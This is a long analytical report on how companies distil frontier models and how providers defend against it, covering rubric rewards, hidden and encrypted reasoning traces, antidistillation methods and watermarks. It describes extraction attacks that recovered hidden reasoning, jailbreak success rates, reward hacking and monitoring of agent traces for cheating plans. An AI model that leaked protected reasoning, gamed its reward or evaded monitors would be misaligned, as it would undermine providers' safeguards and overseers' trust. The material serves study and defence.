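Training then makes the complete answer much more likely, the 7-point answer slightly more likely, and the other two less likely. The extractor repeats this with thousands of prompts.

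A simple pass or fail would teach the student less. If only a complete answer passed, the 7-point answer would fail along with the 3-point one, and training would push the student away from both equally. If all four failed, every score would equal the mean and the student would learn nothing. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) supports this for rewriting search queries, where how finely the reward distinguished between answers mattered as well as whether it was correct. Rubrics can help even where an automatic check exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes maths training in which rubrics penalise faulty steps that happen to lead to the right answer.

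In the warfarin example, the teacher model returns four numbers. They contain no reasoning and no answer to copy, so hiding all of the model's reasoning does not protect them. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek of collecting this kind of data. A provider could protect it by refusing to grade, but many ordinary customers use models for grading, for example to score their own support staff's replies.

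A teacher model can also write the grading rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o to turn reference answers to medical and scientific questions into rubrics of 7 to 20 weighted items, then used those rubrics to train smaller models.

The grader can be cheap. In *Autorubric* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash graded a student model's answers over 50 training steps for about $12 in total. The student's average score rose slightly, from 0.756 to 0.795 out of 1, but the researchers picked the best version of the student using the same prompts they used to report that gain. When a different model graded fresh answers, the result was inconclusive.

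Using an outside grader for a whole training run would take many requests. DeepSeek first trained a version of R1 purely by reinforcement learning, generating 512 answers at each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million in total. Programs checked those answers, but if Claude had graded them one at a time, the roughly 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic counted in February would have covered fewer than 300 steps.

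An extractor can get round this by training its own grader on a sample of the teacher's judgements. *DeepSeek-R1* describes an in-house version, in which DeepSeek's V3 model judged each pair of answers four times. The company kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and used them to train a reward model that could score any number of new answers. That took at least 264,000 judgements, far fewer than 5.3 million.

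Graders of this kind are vulnerable to reward hacking, where the student learns to earn higher scores without getting better at the task. DeepSeek ran into this problem and used these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage.

Extractors can also use new tasks for reinforcement learning, and Anthropic says that some want tens of thousands of unique tasks for this purpose. If a program can check the solutions, the extractor can reuse each task without querying the teacher again. The *s1* results suggest why good problems are valuable, since training on 1,000 well-chosen questions worked far better than training on 1,000 random ones.

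### How much of the teacher's ability transfers

Anthropic says that distillation lets competitors acquire powerful capabilities with a fraction of the time and money needed to develop them independently. DeepSeek's experiment supports this for contest maths, but the student model has to be good already. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares Qwen models of different sizes after training on the same 1,000 traces from *s1*. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 37% of the AIME problems, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 7%. More data can make up for some of a student's weakness. DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on 800,000 samples, solved 40%.

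Scores like these are noisy. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) tested that small DeepSeek model repeatedly, changing only the random seed, and its AIME 2024 score ranged from 18.3% to 36.7%. A difference of a few points between two students therefore means little, although the gap between 7% and 37% is too wide for the random seed to explain.

The *s1* experiment partly supports some critics' objection that distillation passes on the teacher's style more than its skill. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 training solutions correct, yet the student's score nearly doubled. Muennighoff and colleagues had kept the wrong solutions on purpose, to capture the process of reasoning. A thousand examples, almost half of them wrong, can't have taught the student much mathematics. More likely it learned to work at length and check itself, and so made better use of mathematics it already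 knew. If so, it did copy a style, but a useful one. This would also explain why small students, which knew less to begin with, got so little from the same traces.

The improvement isn't just memory of old contest problems. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student solved 46% of AIME 2024, 38% of AIME 2025 and 43% of AIME 2026. DeepSeek released the student in January 2025, before the last two contests. The comparison maths model, which did not have the student's training, scored below 2% on all three.

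Transfer to other subjects is less consistent. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, training a Llama student on full R1 traces lowered its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 13.1% to 9.8%. They attribute the drop to the mathematical style of the reasoning and a mismatch in format. In a later run with GPT-5.4 mini as the teacher, they trained Llama on answers alone for the programming questions, and its score on an easier coding test rose from 20.7% to 51.2%. An extractor who wants programming skill therefore has to collect and prepare data for programming.

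Student models also lag in science. *DeepDistill* (2025) describes a 72-billion-parameter student, trained by fine-tuning alone, that came within a point of R1 on AIME 2024 (79.2% against 79.8%) but was almost six points behind on PhD-level science. Most of these experiments use short problems with checkable answers, and the students are far smaller than the models the accused companies sell. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether distillation can pass on the ability to run a software project for a week.

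### Whether safeguards survive

Anthropic also argues, without giving measurements, that models built by illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" the original's safeguards. This must be true of safeguards that run outside the model, such as filters that block requests about weapons, because they stay on the provider's servers. A student model can learn the original's trained refusals only if the extractor collects examples of them, and someone who wants coding skill has little reason to do so.

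Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) state in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that distilled models often lose the teacher's safety training. They cite two earlier papers for this, but their own experiments concern how well students reason.

DeepSeek's tests of R1 show how much a model's safety can depend on an outside filter. When testers wrapped dangerous questions in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time without DeepSeek's filter and 4.3% of the time with it. Anyone who downloads R1 gets the model without the filter. DeepSeek ran these tests itself, with GPT-4o as the judge, but outsiders can repeat the tests without the filter because R1's weights are public.

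The same tests make it harder to blame distillation for weak safeguards. Without a filter, V3, which DeepSeek built from the same base model as R1, gave unsafe answers to 36.4% of the jailbreak prompts, less than half R1's rate. The main difference is that R1 was trained to reason, largely by reinforcement learning, and this training may weaken a model's refusals regardless of the teacher. Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3's safeguards are easy to bypass is therefore poor evidence that distillation removed them.

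Without jailbreaks, unfiltered R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the questions, only slightly more than GPT-4o's 22.0%. DeepSeek had trained it partly on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. A company that distils another's model can also train the student on such data, so how well the student refuses dangerous requests depends a good deal on whether its developer does this.

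## Hiding the reasoning trace

A provider can hide a model's reasoning trace by showing customers none of it, showing them only a summary, or giving them the whole trace in encrypted form. It can also train the model to refuse requests to repeat its reasoning, and filter the output in case the model repeats it anyway. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google combine these measures differently, and all three tightened them in 2026.

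### What customers can read

Anthropic hides the reasoning of its newer Claude models by default. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's API documentation, the response has an empty field where the reasoning would go. Customers still pay for the reasoning at the price of ordinary output. Anthropic presents the setting as a way to get the answer sooner.

No setting returns the raw trace, but customers can ask for a summary. A different model reads the trace and writes the summary, which Claude never receives. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but Anthropic switched to summaries with Claude 4, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*.

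Some reasoning summaries omit very little. In one of Anthropic's examples, a customer asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the summary lists all three divisions and the result, so a student model trained on it would miss almost none of the reasoning.

OpenAI and Google also provide summaries. An OpenAI response can contain both the summary and the encrypted trace, as a developer's example in the forum thread *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)* shows.

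A customer might also ask the model to write its reasoning into the answer. OpenAI trains its models not to comply. Anthropic warns developers that six recent Claude models may refuse such a request, in which case the API labels the refusal "reasoning_extraction". An honest developer who wants to see how Claude reached an answer could also be refused, so Anthropic tells developers to read the summary instead.

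Filtering covers cases where the model complies with a request to reveal its reasoning. Tom's Hardware reports that after the July campaign, OpenAI added checks to hold back text that might expose reasoning. Many applications stream the answer, meaning the API sends it a few words at a time as the model writes. A filter has to catch leaked reasoning before it is sent, because the provider can't take it back.

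### One conversation in two requests

Anthropic's documentation page *Preserved thinking* has a short example of an encrypted reasoning block in use. A developer's program tells Claude it is a coding agent and passes on a user's request to fix a failing test. Claude reasons about the request and asks which file the test is in.

The API returns two items. One is a "thinking block" with an empty text field and a long string of characters, called a signature, that contains Claude's full reasoning in encrypted form. The other is Claude's question in plain text. The program shows the user the question and saves both items. (A developer who went looking for Claude's reasoning in the logs on his own computer found a signature of 600 characters and no text, as he describes in a blog post: McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*.)

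The user replies with the name of the file. The program then sends Anthropic's server the whole conversation, including the original instructions, the user's request, the encrypted block, Claude's question and the file name. The server decrypts the block and replaces it with the reasoning. Claude reads everything, including its earlier reasoning, and continues.

Suppose Claude had inferred that the test probably fails because a login token expires. Without the reasoning block, Claude would have only its earlier request for a file name and would have to infer the likely cause again.

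Anthropic lets the developer leave the block out in a simple exchange like this one, but requires it when the developer sends back the result of a tool call made by Claude. Google has a similar rule for Gemini 3. In an example from Google's *Thought signatures*, a user asks Gemini to check a flight and, if it is delayed, book a taxi for two hours before departure. Gemini calls the developer's software to check the flight, receives the new departure time of noon, and books the taxi for 10 a.m. If the software sends the flight result without the encrypted block, the API rejects the request.

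### Why the provider sends the block at all

A provider could keep the reasoning on its own servers, but some customers don't want a provider to store their conversations. A hospital, for example, might send prompts that contain patient records, and the model's reasoning would probably repeat parts of them. With an encrypted block, the customer stores the reasoning and the provider can delete it between requests. OpenAI's API reference gives this as the purpose of its encrypted blocks, in a passage that a developer quotes in the forum thread *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API (cookbook)*.

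The provider could also discard the reasoning after each response, which would be safer still but would make the model perform worse. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* compares the block to a "save state" and warns that without it, the model "forgets" its reasoning while a tool is running. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* tells developers that models perform best, and cost least, when they can see their earlier reasoning.

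OpenAI offers storage on its servers. In *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a developer complained that the API would not return encrypted reasoning for stored responses. The developer therefore couldn't move a conversation to another project partway through or resume it after 30 days. A provider worried about extraction would see both restrictions as advantages, since an extractor can't copy encrypted reasoning that never leaves the server.

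### What the encryption guarantees

The block is encrypted with a key that only the provider has, so nobody else can read it. It also carries proof of where it came from (authentication), so the API can detect when a customer alters the block or passes off their own writing as Claude's reasoning. Without that check, someone could try to persuade the model to do a harmful task by inventing reasoning in which it had already agreed.

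Neither guarantee covers what happens after the server decrypts the block. The model has to read the reasoning as ordinary text, and any model that can read a text can also write it out. An extractor who gets a model to do so does not need to break the encryption. The secrecy of a trace therefore depends on the least reliable model that the provider allows to read it.

Authentication proves that Claude produced the reasoning block, but not that the sender is the customer who first received it or that the rest of the conversation is unchanged.

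In August 2026, researchers reported that they had recovered hidden reasoning from all three providers' APIs. According to Tom's Hardware, they could no longer repeat the attacks once the providers had acknowledged their report. Outsiders have therefore tested both the flaw and the fix, which is rare in this field, but their second test did not cover attacks they hadn't thought of.

### Tying the block to a conversation, an account and a model

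The main remedy is for the API to reject a block sent back in a different context from the one in which it was produced. Anthropic began doing this with Claude Fable 5.1. When a customer sends a block back, the API checks that the instructions, the list of tools and all the messages before the block are the same as when Claude produced it.

In the example of the failing test, the program can add the file name to the end of the conversation, but if it also rewrites the instruction that Claude is a coding agent, the API returns an error. The developer can choose to have the API remove the reasoning block instead, in which case Claude answers without its earlier reasoning. Anthropic says the check is meant to stop anyone from taking reasoning produced under one set of instructions and replaying it under another, possibly hostile, set.

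Anthropic first applied the check to API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because it sees the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. It initially said that later models would enforce the check for all users. According to its help page on the change, however, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 exempt older accounts, and only Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 apply the check to everyone. The exemption saves established customers a good deal of work, but it also lets an extractor who controls an older account avoid the check.

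On four of its models, Anthropic also ties each block to the account that created it. Other accounts in the same organisation can use the block. If anyone else sends it, the API drops the reasoning and processes the request without returning an error.

Anthropic gives two reasons. The first is privacy, since a developer who shares a transcript can't see what private information the encrypted reasoning contains. The second is that account bans work better, because an extractor who has saved thousands of transcripts can no longer move them to a new account after Anthropic closes the old one. This could matter a great deal, since the extractors Anthropic has accused used thousands of accounts each.

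OpenAI made a similar repair after the July campaign. Tom's Hardware reports that it closed a route that let someone recover another user's reasoning if they already had it in encrypted form. It also strengthened the protections between users, workspaces, organisations and model families.

Limiting which models can read a reasoning block most directly addresses the problem of the least reliable model. Anthropic mostly lets reasoning move up to a more capable model but not down. It says this is because less capable models have weaker safeguards. On Anthropic's own API, a customer who switches from Opus 5.5 to the stronger Fable 5.1 keeps the earlier reasoning, but loses it when switching in the other direction. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read each other's blocks, but no other model can read them.

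The table compares the three companies' practice.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer can read | A summary | Nothing by default on newer models, a summary on request | A summary |
| Where the reasoning stays between requests | On OpenAI's servers or in an encrypted block | In an encrypted block | In an encrypted block |
| What the company ties the block to | The conversation, with added protections between users, organisations and model families | The conversation, the account and the model, depending on the Claude version | Not stated |
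| What happens if earlier messages change | The API drops the later reasoning | The API returns an error or drops the reasoning, as the developer chooses | Not stated |

None of these ties stops a model from repeating its reasoning in the same conversation, to the customer who paid for it. Storing the reasoning on the server doesn't stop this either, because the model still reads its earlier reasoning. The provider has only refusals and filters to prevent this.

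### How well the new defences work

The best figures on this come from OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a test in which automated attackers tried to recover the reasoning a model had produced for an earlier prompt, adapting their methods as they went. On average they succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards. Against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones, they succeeded 0.2% of the time.

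The first number is remarkable because OpenAI had been withholding its models' reasoning since o1, yet the attacks it tested could still extract that reasoning from its flagship model more than half the time. The second number is harder to interpret because OpenAI changed the model and the safeguards together, so the comparison doesn't show which made the difference. Nobody outside the company has repeated the test, and it covers only the attacks that OpenAI's automated system could find.

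If a 0.2% success rate held for every request, an extractor would need about 500,000 attempts to collect 1,000 traces, the size of the final training set in the *s1* experiment. An operation on the scale of Alibaba's alleged campaign could make that many attempts, but they would be much easier to notice than the same number of ordinary coding questions.

*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026), a blog post of 23 November, describes two of the changes behind the new figure. If a customer edits an earlier message, OpenAI's API now drops the reasoning that came after it, much as Anthropic's can. OpenAI also scans what its models write when they call a tool, because customers can read tool calls and a model could put its reasoning there instead of in the answer. In September, OpenAI had acknowledged that it needed more checks against such attacks and said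 that it still had to bring partner-hosted versions of its models up to the same standard.

Hiding the trace is worth the effort only if extractors get worse results from summaries. Javaheri and colleagues found that in maths this disadvantage nearly disappeared after reinforcement learning. But according to O'Shei's account, an internal OpenAI study of cyber skills found that student models trained on exact traces did better than those trained on what customers can normally see, even after some reinforcement learning. Both findings could be right, since a summary of a long hacking task probably leaves out more than a summary of a maths problem.

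### The cost to developers

Many ordinary programs edit their conversations. Some put the current time into the instructions with every request. Some add a reminder for the model and delete it on the next turn so that reminders don't pile up. Others shorten a long conversation by replacing the oldest messages with a summary and keeping the recent ones word for word. Anthropic lists all of these as changes that cause its check to invalidate the later reasoning.

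Anthropic has built replacements for most of them. For instance, a program can send new instructions as an extra message at the end of the conversation, or have Anthropic's server shorten the conversation. A developer can also summarise the conversation and start a new one without the old blocks, which needs no special feature. But developers still have to find and rewrite the affected code. If they let the API drop the blocks in the meantime, their bills can rise, because dropping reasoning can make Claude's responses significantly longer.

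The limits on models also create a problem for services that send hard requests to an expensive model and easy ones to a cheap model. Whenever such a service moves a conversation to the cheap model, it loses the reasoning it paid the expensive one to produce.

### The transparency objection

O'Shei complains more broadly that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to find out what an autonomous agent did and why. He concedes that a reasoning trace isn't always reliable, but says it often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong. He argues that seeing it can let a customer stop the agent before it does something destructive.

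Suppose a company asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent wrongly concludes that a folder of old backups is safe to delete. Someone who sees only the agent's actions would learn of the mistake when the agent issues the delete command, while someone reading the trace could notice it earlier.

The customer's own software usually carries out the command, so it can still ask a person to approve any deletion first. But when the reasoning trace is hidden, the customer loses the early warning and the explanation that would help that person decide.

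Summaries restore some of this. On several recent models, Anthropic also offers progress updates, which are short notes that Claude writes between tool calls for the person watching. A customer can display these while the rest of the reasoning stays hidden. Anthropic says the models write fewer updates at higher effort and in long chains of tool calls, which is when a person supervising an agent would most want them.

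Customers also have to trust Anthropic's claim that the summaries preserve the key ideas, because nobody can check it without the full trace. McCanna calls the text he was shown inauthentic, which seems harsh, since Anthropic's documentation describes it as a summary. He also reports that customers could get the full reasoning under an enterprise agreement. That would answer much of O'Shei's complaint for companies that the provider has reason to trust, but it wouldn't help small developers who lack the money or standing to negotiate such an agreement.

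Hiding the trace hurts outside researchers more than most customers, because the trace itself is often what they want to study. A researcher might want to know whether a model's trace contains a plan to cheat on a test while its answer gives an innocent explanation. A summary written by another model could easily leave out the sentence that reveals the plan.

Researchers can use models with public traces, as Zhang and colleagues did when they chose R1 as a teacher, but the findings may not carry over to the frontier models. Javaheri and colleagues got their Claude and GPT traces through a weakness that the providers have since fixed, so outsiders may find it hard to repeat their comparison on newer models.

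### What the provider can still see

A provider that hides reasoning traces from customers can still read them, because it runs the model and holds the key to any encrypted traces. It can read the reasoning as the model writes it and use it to catch a misbehaving agent. The objection that hidden reasoning makes AI systems impossible to monitor is therefore overstated.

But a provider can't fully replace the customer in monitoring an agent. It may see the agent decide to delete backups without knowing that they are the customer's only copy. Customers and regulators also have no direct way to check how closely a provider watches, or what it does when it finds a problem. If it publishes figures on its monitoring, they have to take them on trust, as they do with figures on extraction.

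Customers who don't let the provider store their data pose a further difficulty. If an agent does damage and someone investigates a week later, the provider may have no record of the agent's reasoning. But the customer may still have the encrypted block, which the provider can decrypt. The provider could agree to do this for an auditor after a serious incident. That would give the customer an explanation without helping an extractor, who needs thousands of traces.

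## Changing or marking the text that is released

A provider that hides its model's reasoning from extractors also hides it from honest customers. Antidistillation is an attempt to release the reasoning safely by changing the text so that people can still read and use it, but a student model trained on it learns badly. Watermarking does not prevent copying, but it lets the provider show afterwards that somebody trained a student model on its outputs, because the student picks up a hidden mark from the text during training.

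Most published tests use small open models. The teacher is usually a 7-billion-parameter Qwen that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, and the student is usually Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2. Researchers test both on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, and on the harder MATH. Without any defence, this teacher solves about 89% of the GSM8K problems.

### Antidistillation sampling

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, changed how the teacher picks each token. Normally it picks at random according to its own probabilities. Under their method, it also favours tokens that would make a student worse. The provider doesn't know which student an extractor will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in. The teacher picks token x with probability

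P(x) = (1/Z) · exp( (1/τ) · log p(x) + λ · Δ(x) )

where p(x) is the probability the teacher would ordinarily give the token after everything written so far. The temperature τ controls how random the choice is, and at τ = 1 it leaves the teacher's probabilities unchanged. Δ(x) measures how much harm the token would do to the proxy, λ sets how much that harm counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. At λ = 0, this is ordinary sampling.

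The obvious way to calculate Δ would be to train the proxy on each possible next token and see how much worse it became at a benchmark. That would be hopelessly slow, because the vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. They calculate once, in advance, the direction g in which changing the proxy's parameters θ would increase its error fastest. They then keep a second copy of the proxy, moved a tiny distance ε in that direction, and compare the two copies:

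Δ(x) = [ log p(x; θ + εg) − log p(x; θ) ] / ε

Here p(x; θ) is the probability that a proxy with parameters θ assigns to the token x. Δ is positive if the damaged copy assigns x a higher probability than the original proxy does. The shortcut works because training the proxy on x moves its parameters along the gradient of log p(x), which changes the error in proportion to the inner product of that gradient with g. The same inner product is the rate at which log p(x) changes when the parameters move along g, so running each copy once gives Δ for every token in the vocabulary.

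Suppose the teacher is working on the pens problem and has written "Twelve pens make". The table uses invented values of Δ, with τ = 1.

| Next token | Teacher's probability | Δ | Probability at λ = 0.2 | Probability at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| four | 0.60 | −1 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| several | 0.30 | +1 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| three | 0.10 | +2 | 0.15 | 0.42 |

For "four" at λ = 0.2, the calculation is 0.60 × e^(−0.2) = 0.491. Dividing by 1.007, the total for all three tokens, gives a probability of 0.49. Tokens that teach a student model badly often mislead readers too. The vague "several" does readers little harm, but the probability of the wrong answer, "three", rises from 10% to 15%, and to 42% at the stronger setting.

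The experiments show the same trade-off. Savani and colleagues could make a student worse than it had been before training while the teacher kept 70% accuracy. Simply making the teacher more random had the same effect only once its accuracy had dropped to 20%. But accuracy measures only final answers. At a setting where the teacher scored 70.8%, it correctly answered a problem about a painter's sales, but its working included the word "fiber" over and over, followed by a claim that its main role is to provide XML-RPC requests.

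An extractor can easily spot text like this. Hartman and colleagues found that on MATH, 41% of the tokens in such traces were repetition. When they simulated an extractor who asks each question four times and keeps the longest response with a correct answer, a small Gemma student's score rose from 7.9% to 11.0%.

Javaheri and colleagues tested what happens if the extractor adds reinforcement learning after training on the poisoned traces, using a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 0.5-billion-parameter student. They tried the defence at three strengths, at which the teacher lost 10%, 30% and 86% of its own accuracy. After reinforcement learning, students from the two milder settings almost caught up with a student trained on clean traces. They also beat a student trained by reinforcement learning alone, so even the poisoned traces were useful to the extractor. Only the strongest setting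 did lasting harm to the student, and at that setting the teacher could hardly solve the problems itself. The researchers doubt that a provider would accept even the 10% loss.

### Building the defence into the teacher

Antidistillation sampling has to run the proxy alongside the teacher for every token. DOGe (defensive output generation), published by Pingzhi Li and colleagues in 2025, avoids this by fine-tuning the teacher's last layer in advance. The goal is to maximise the teacher's performance minus λ times the performance of a student distilled from it. Training therefore keeps the teacher accurate while pushing its outputs away from what proxy students would predict.

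The provider can't adjust DOGe for a particular customer without retraining the model. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) compared DOGe with its own method on GSM8K and MATH, and found that DOGe lowered the teacher's accuracy and hurt students less than the paper's method did. A grading model gave DOGe's traces 2.40 out of 5 for quality, against 4.01 for the originals. Hartman and colleagues left DOGe out of their comparison because they expect a model retrained on a few benchmarks to forget other skills. Neither group tested students that filter or paraphrase DOGe's traces.

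*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) leaves the teacher unchanged and adds a small trainable module, called an adapter, that adjusts the teacher's logits, the scores from which a model calculates its next-token probabilities. Each round of training slightly changes a proxy's parameters so that it predicts the teacher's text less well. The adapter then learns to shift the teacher's probabilities towards what the altered proxy would write. Other parts of the training pull the adapter back towards the original teacher to keep the text accurate and fluent. When the two aims conflict, the procedure gives antidistillation more weight so that the other aim doesn't cancel it.

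The result, CALA, takes 22% longer per batch than the undefended teacher, whereas antidistillation sampling takes about three and a half times as long. The provider can also set CALA's strength anywhere between 0 and 1 when the model generates a response.

The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K after training on each kind of trace. In the filtering columns, the extractor first discards the 20% of traces that are least likely under its own base model.

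| Teacher's accuracy | Student, CALA | Student, sampling | Student after filtering, CALA | Student after filtering, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 90% | 55.5% | 61.0% | 56.4% | 59.6% |
| About 84% | 50.8% | 55.7% | 54.0% | 56.7% |
| About 79% | 47.3% | 50.4% | 51.8% | 50.0% |
| About 65% | 34.2% | 38.6% | 44.6% | 41.3% |

CALA protects better than sampling without filtering, but both give only modest protection. If the provider keeps the teacher model at full accuracy, the student still reaches 55.5%. Reducing the student to 34.2% lowers the teacher's accuracy by about 25 points, and the extractor can recover ten of the student's lost points with a simple filter.

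The reasoning also suffers. In a blind check of 50 traces from each method, Dao and colleagues found strictly valid reasoning in 36 of CALA's and 31 of sampling's. (They didn't include undefended traces, so some of the errors may be the teacher's own.)

### Editing finished traces

Ma and colleagues let the teacher write normally, then have a second model rewrite the trace before anyone sees it. To find the best instruction for the rewriter, they had a language model propose candidates and trained small proxy students on the text each one produced. The instruction that hurt the students' performance most was to use esoteric and densely technical vocabulary, and it included no request for false steps.

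On GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B scored 57.7% after training on the original traces and 8.6% after training on the rewritten ones. On MATH, its score fell from 15.4% to 8.2%. The teacher's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 88.8% to 91.6% because the rewriter, a 120-billion-parameter model, corrected the 7-billion-parameter teacher's mistakes. A provider defending its best model would not get this benefit, because it has no better model to do the rewriting.

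Two other runs are therefore more informative. In one, with a 7-billion-parameter rewriter, the teacher scored 88.1% and the student 30.2%. In the other, the teacher and the rewriter were both the 120-billion-parameter model, and the teacher's score fell only from 93.5% to 93.3%, while the student's fell from 54.5% to 19.9%. No other method here lowers the student's score so much while reducing the teacher's accuracy so little.

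Rewriting instead makes the traces less useful to readers. The grading model rated the rewritten traces almost as highly as the originals, at 3.83 against 4.01. But the instruction was explicitly to make the reasoning unclear to non-specialists, and many paying customers are non-specialists.

Ma and colleagues also tried paraphrasing the traces before training students on them, and those students did even worse. However, they paraphrased with Parrot, a 2021 tool that tended to break up the structure of the reasoning. An extractor would more likely use a current language model. Zhang and colleagues used one to turn R1's summaries into useful training traces, and a rewritten trace should keep more of the original steps than a summary does. Using such a model to translate the rewritten traces back into plain language might well undo the defence.

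Hartman and colleagues delete sentences instead of rewriting them. Their method, TARS, targets sentences that strongly influence the rest of a trace, such as "Wait, I made a mistake". It finds them using the teacher's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of a text draws on earlier parts. Some of the components that compute attention consistently focus on the same few sentences, and TARS scores each sentence by the attention these components give it from much later in the trace. It then deletes up to a set number of sentences, first expressions of doubt, then plans, then self-checks. TARS keeps the final answer, so the teacher's accuracy doesn't change.

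This fits the *s1* experiment, which suggested that students gain mainly by learning to keep working and check themselves. If so, TARS deletes the sentences most useful to them. On MATH and GSM8K, students generally did worse as TARS removed more sentences, while removing random sentences did much less harm. TARS also worked with a larger teacher, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma, on harder maths. But it had no effect on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge of many subjects, and little effect on a 1-billion-parameter Llama student on MATH.

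Against TARS, the Gemma student scored 11.9% whether or not the extractor asked four times and kept the longest correct response. That is still slightly higher than the 11.0% it reached against antidistillation sampling, so TARS held up better mainly because it had lowered the student's score less to begin with.

The edited traces quickly become hard to follow as TARS deletes more sentences. On GSM8K, where the reasoning is short, a grading model's rating fell from 4.89 out of 5 to 3.12 when TARS could delete up to ten sentences, and to 1.06 when it could delete up to thirty. Deleting sentences that express doubt also makes the reasoning look more certain than it was, which would mislead a customer who reads the trace to decide whether to trust the answer.

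Hartman and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how detectable such deletions are. The divergence between edited and normal text is at most k · m · log(1/γ), where k is the number of deleted passages, m is how many earlier tokens influence the next one, and γ is the smallest probability the model gives any token it might write. This limit is too high to guarantee that the deletions are hard to detect. With k = 10, m = 1,000 and γ = 0.01, it is about 46,000, while a divergence of 5 would usually be enough to tell the two kinds of text apart.

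The table shows which countermeasures researchers have tried against each method.

| Method | Filtering or choosing among responses | Paraphrasing | Mixing in other data | Reinforcement learning afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling | Student partly recovers | No test | No test | Student recovers, except at the strongest setting |
| CALA | Student partly recovers | No test | No test | No test |
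| Rewriting | No test | Student gets worse | No test | No test |
| TARS | Student gains nothing | No test | No test | No test |

Ma and colleagues deliberately assume that the extractor copies a single teacher, which leaves out the important case of an extractor that mixes text from several. Anthropic says that Zhipu used models from two American companies at once. If an extractor buys from three providers and only one alters its text, most of the training data will be unaltered.

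Every method in the table alters reasoning traces, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already withhold. The methods would be most useful to a provider that wanted to show customers the full reasoning again. Javaheri and colleagues mention that providers deploy summaries and refusals in sensitive fields such as cybersecurity. They consider antidistillation impractical because any setting that hurts the student also badly hurts the teacher. Their conclusion is fair for antidistillation sampling, the only method they tested. Ma and colleagues' rewriting seems to avoid this problem, but nobody has yet reported whether its effect survives reinforcement learning.

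### Watermarks that a student inherits

Ma and colleagues also used their rewriter to insert watermarks. It added an arbitrary statement such as "x137 = 666" to a tenth of the traces. A student model trained on the traces learns the association, so the provider can prompt a suspect model with "x137 =" and check whether it answers 666.

The table shows results on GSM8K after 5 and 20 queries, with 100 trials for each figure. A false alarm means the test detected the watermark in a model that had not been trained on the teacher's text.

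| Suspect model | Detection, 5 / 20 queries | False alarms, 5 / 20 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% / 100% | 0% / 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55% / 99% | 0% / 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% / 100% | 0% / 0% |

An older method, which replaces words with chosen synonyms, detected at least 94% of the students with five queries. It also raised false alarms in at least 76% of trials, which would make it useless as evidence.

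The low false-alarm rates are encouraging, but they come from repeated tests of the same three models. Before accusing a company, a provider would want to know how often the test gives false alarms across many unrelated models. Even for these three, seeing no false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

The watermark survived paraphrasing, a training method meant to remove watermarks, and a filter that deleted the text around every equals sign. All three lowered the student's accuracy. The filter would ruin mathematical training data even without a watermark, so an extractor would be unlikely to use it. The tests did not include reinforcement learning after distillation.

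The public accusations against Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot lack evidence that a particular model was trained on a particular provider's outputs. Watermarks could provide that evidence, but they would not show how the company got the outputs. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and a developer can also pick up a model's outputs from public web pages. A provider could narrow down the source by putting a different string in the outputs it sends to each suspicious account. It would have to keep the strings secret, since an extractor who knew one could delete it, but it could deposit them with an independent body beforehand to show later that it hadn't made them up.

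Watermarks can also inconvenience customers. Ma and colleagues put theirs in reasoning traces, but a provider that hides its traces would have to put watermarks in summaries or answers. There, a watermark such as "x137 = 666" would be an error that a customer might copy into a spreadsheet.

### Giving suspects weaker answers in silence

The joint advisory of 8 September recommends a different change, called response alteration, in which a provider secretly gives weaker answers to an account it suspects of extraction. The provider could send the requests to a cheaper model, shorten the explanations, or turn up the strength of an adapter like CALA for that account alone.

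This avoids one of Javaheri and colleagues' main objections to altering text, that customers will leave a provider whose defences make its model worse. If the provider identifies extractors correctly, honest customers notice nothing.

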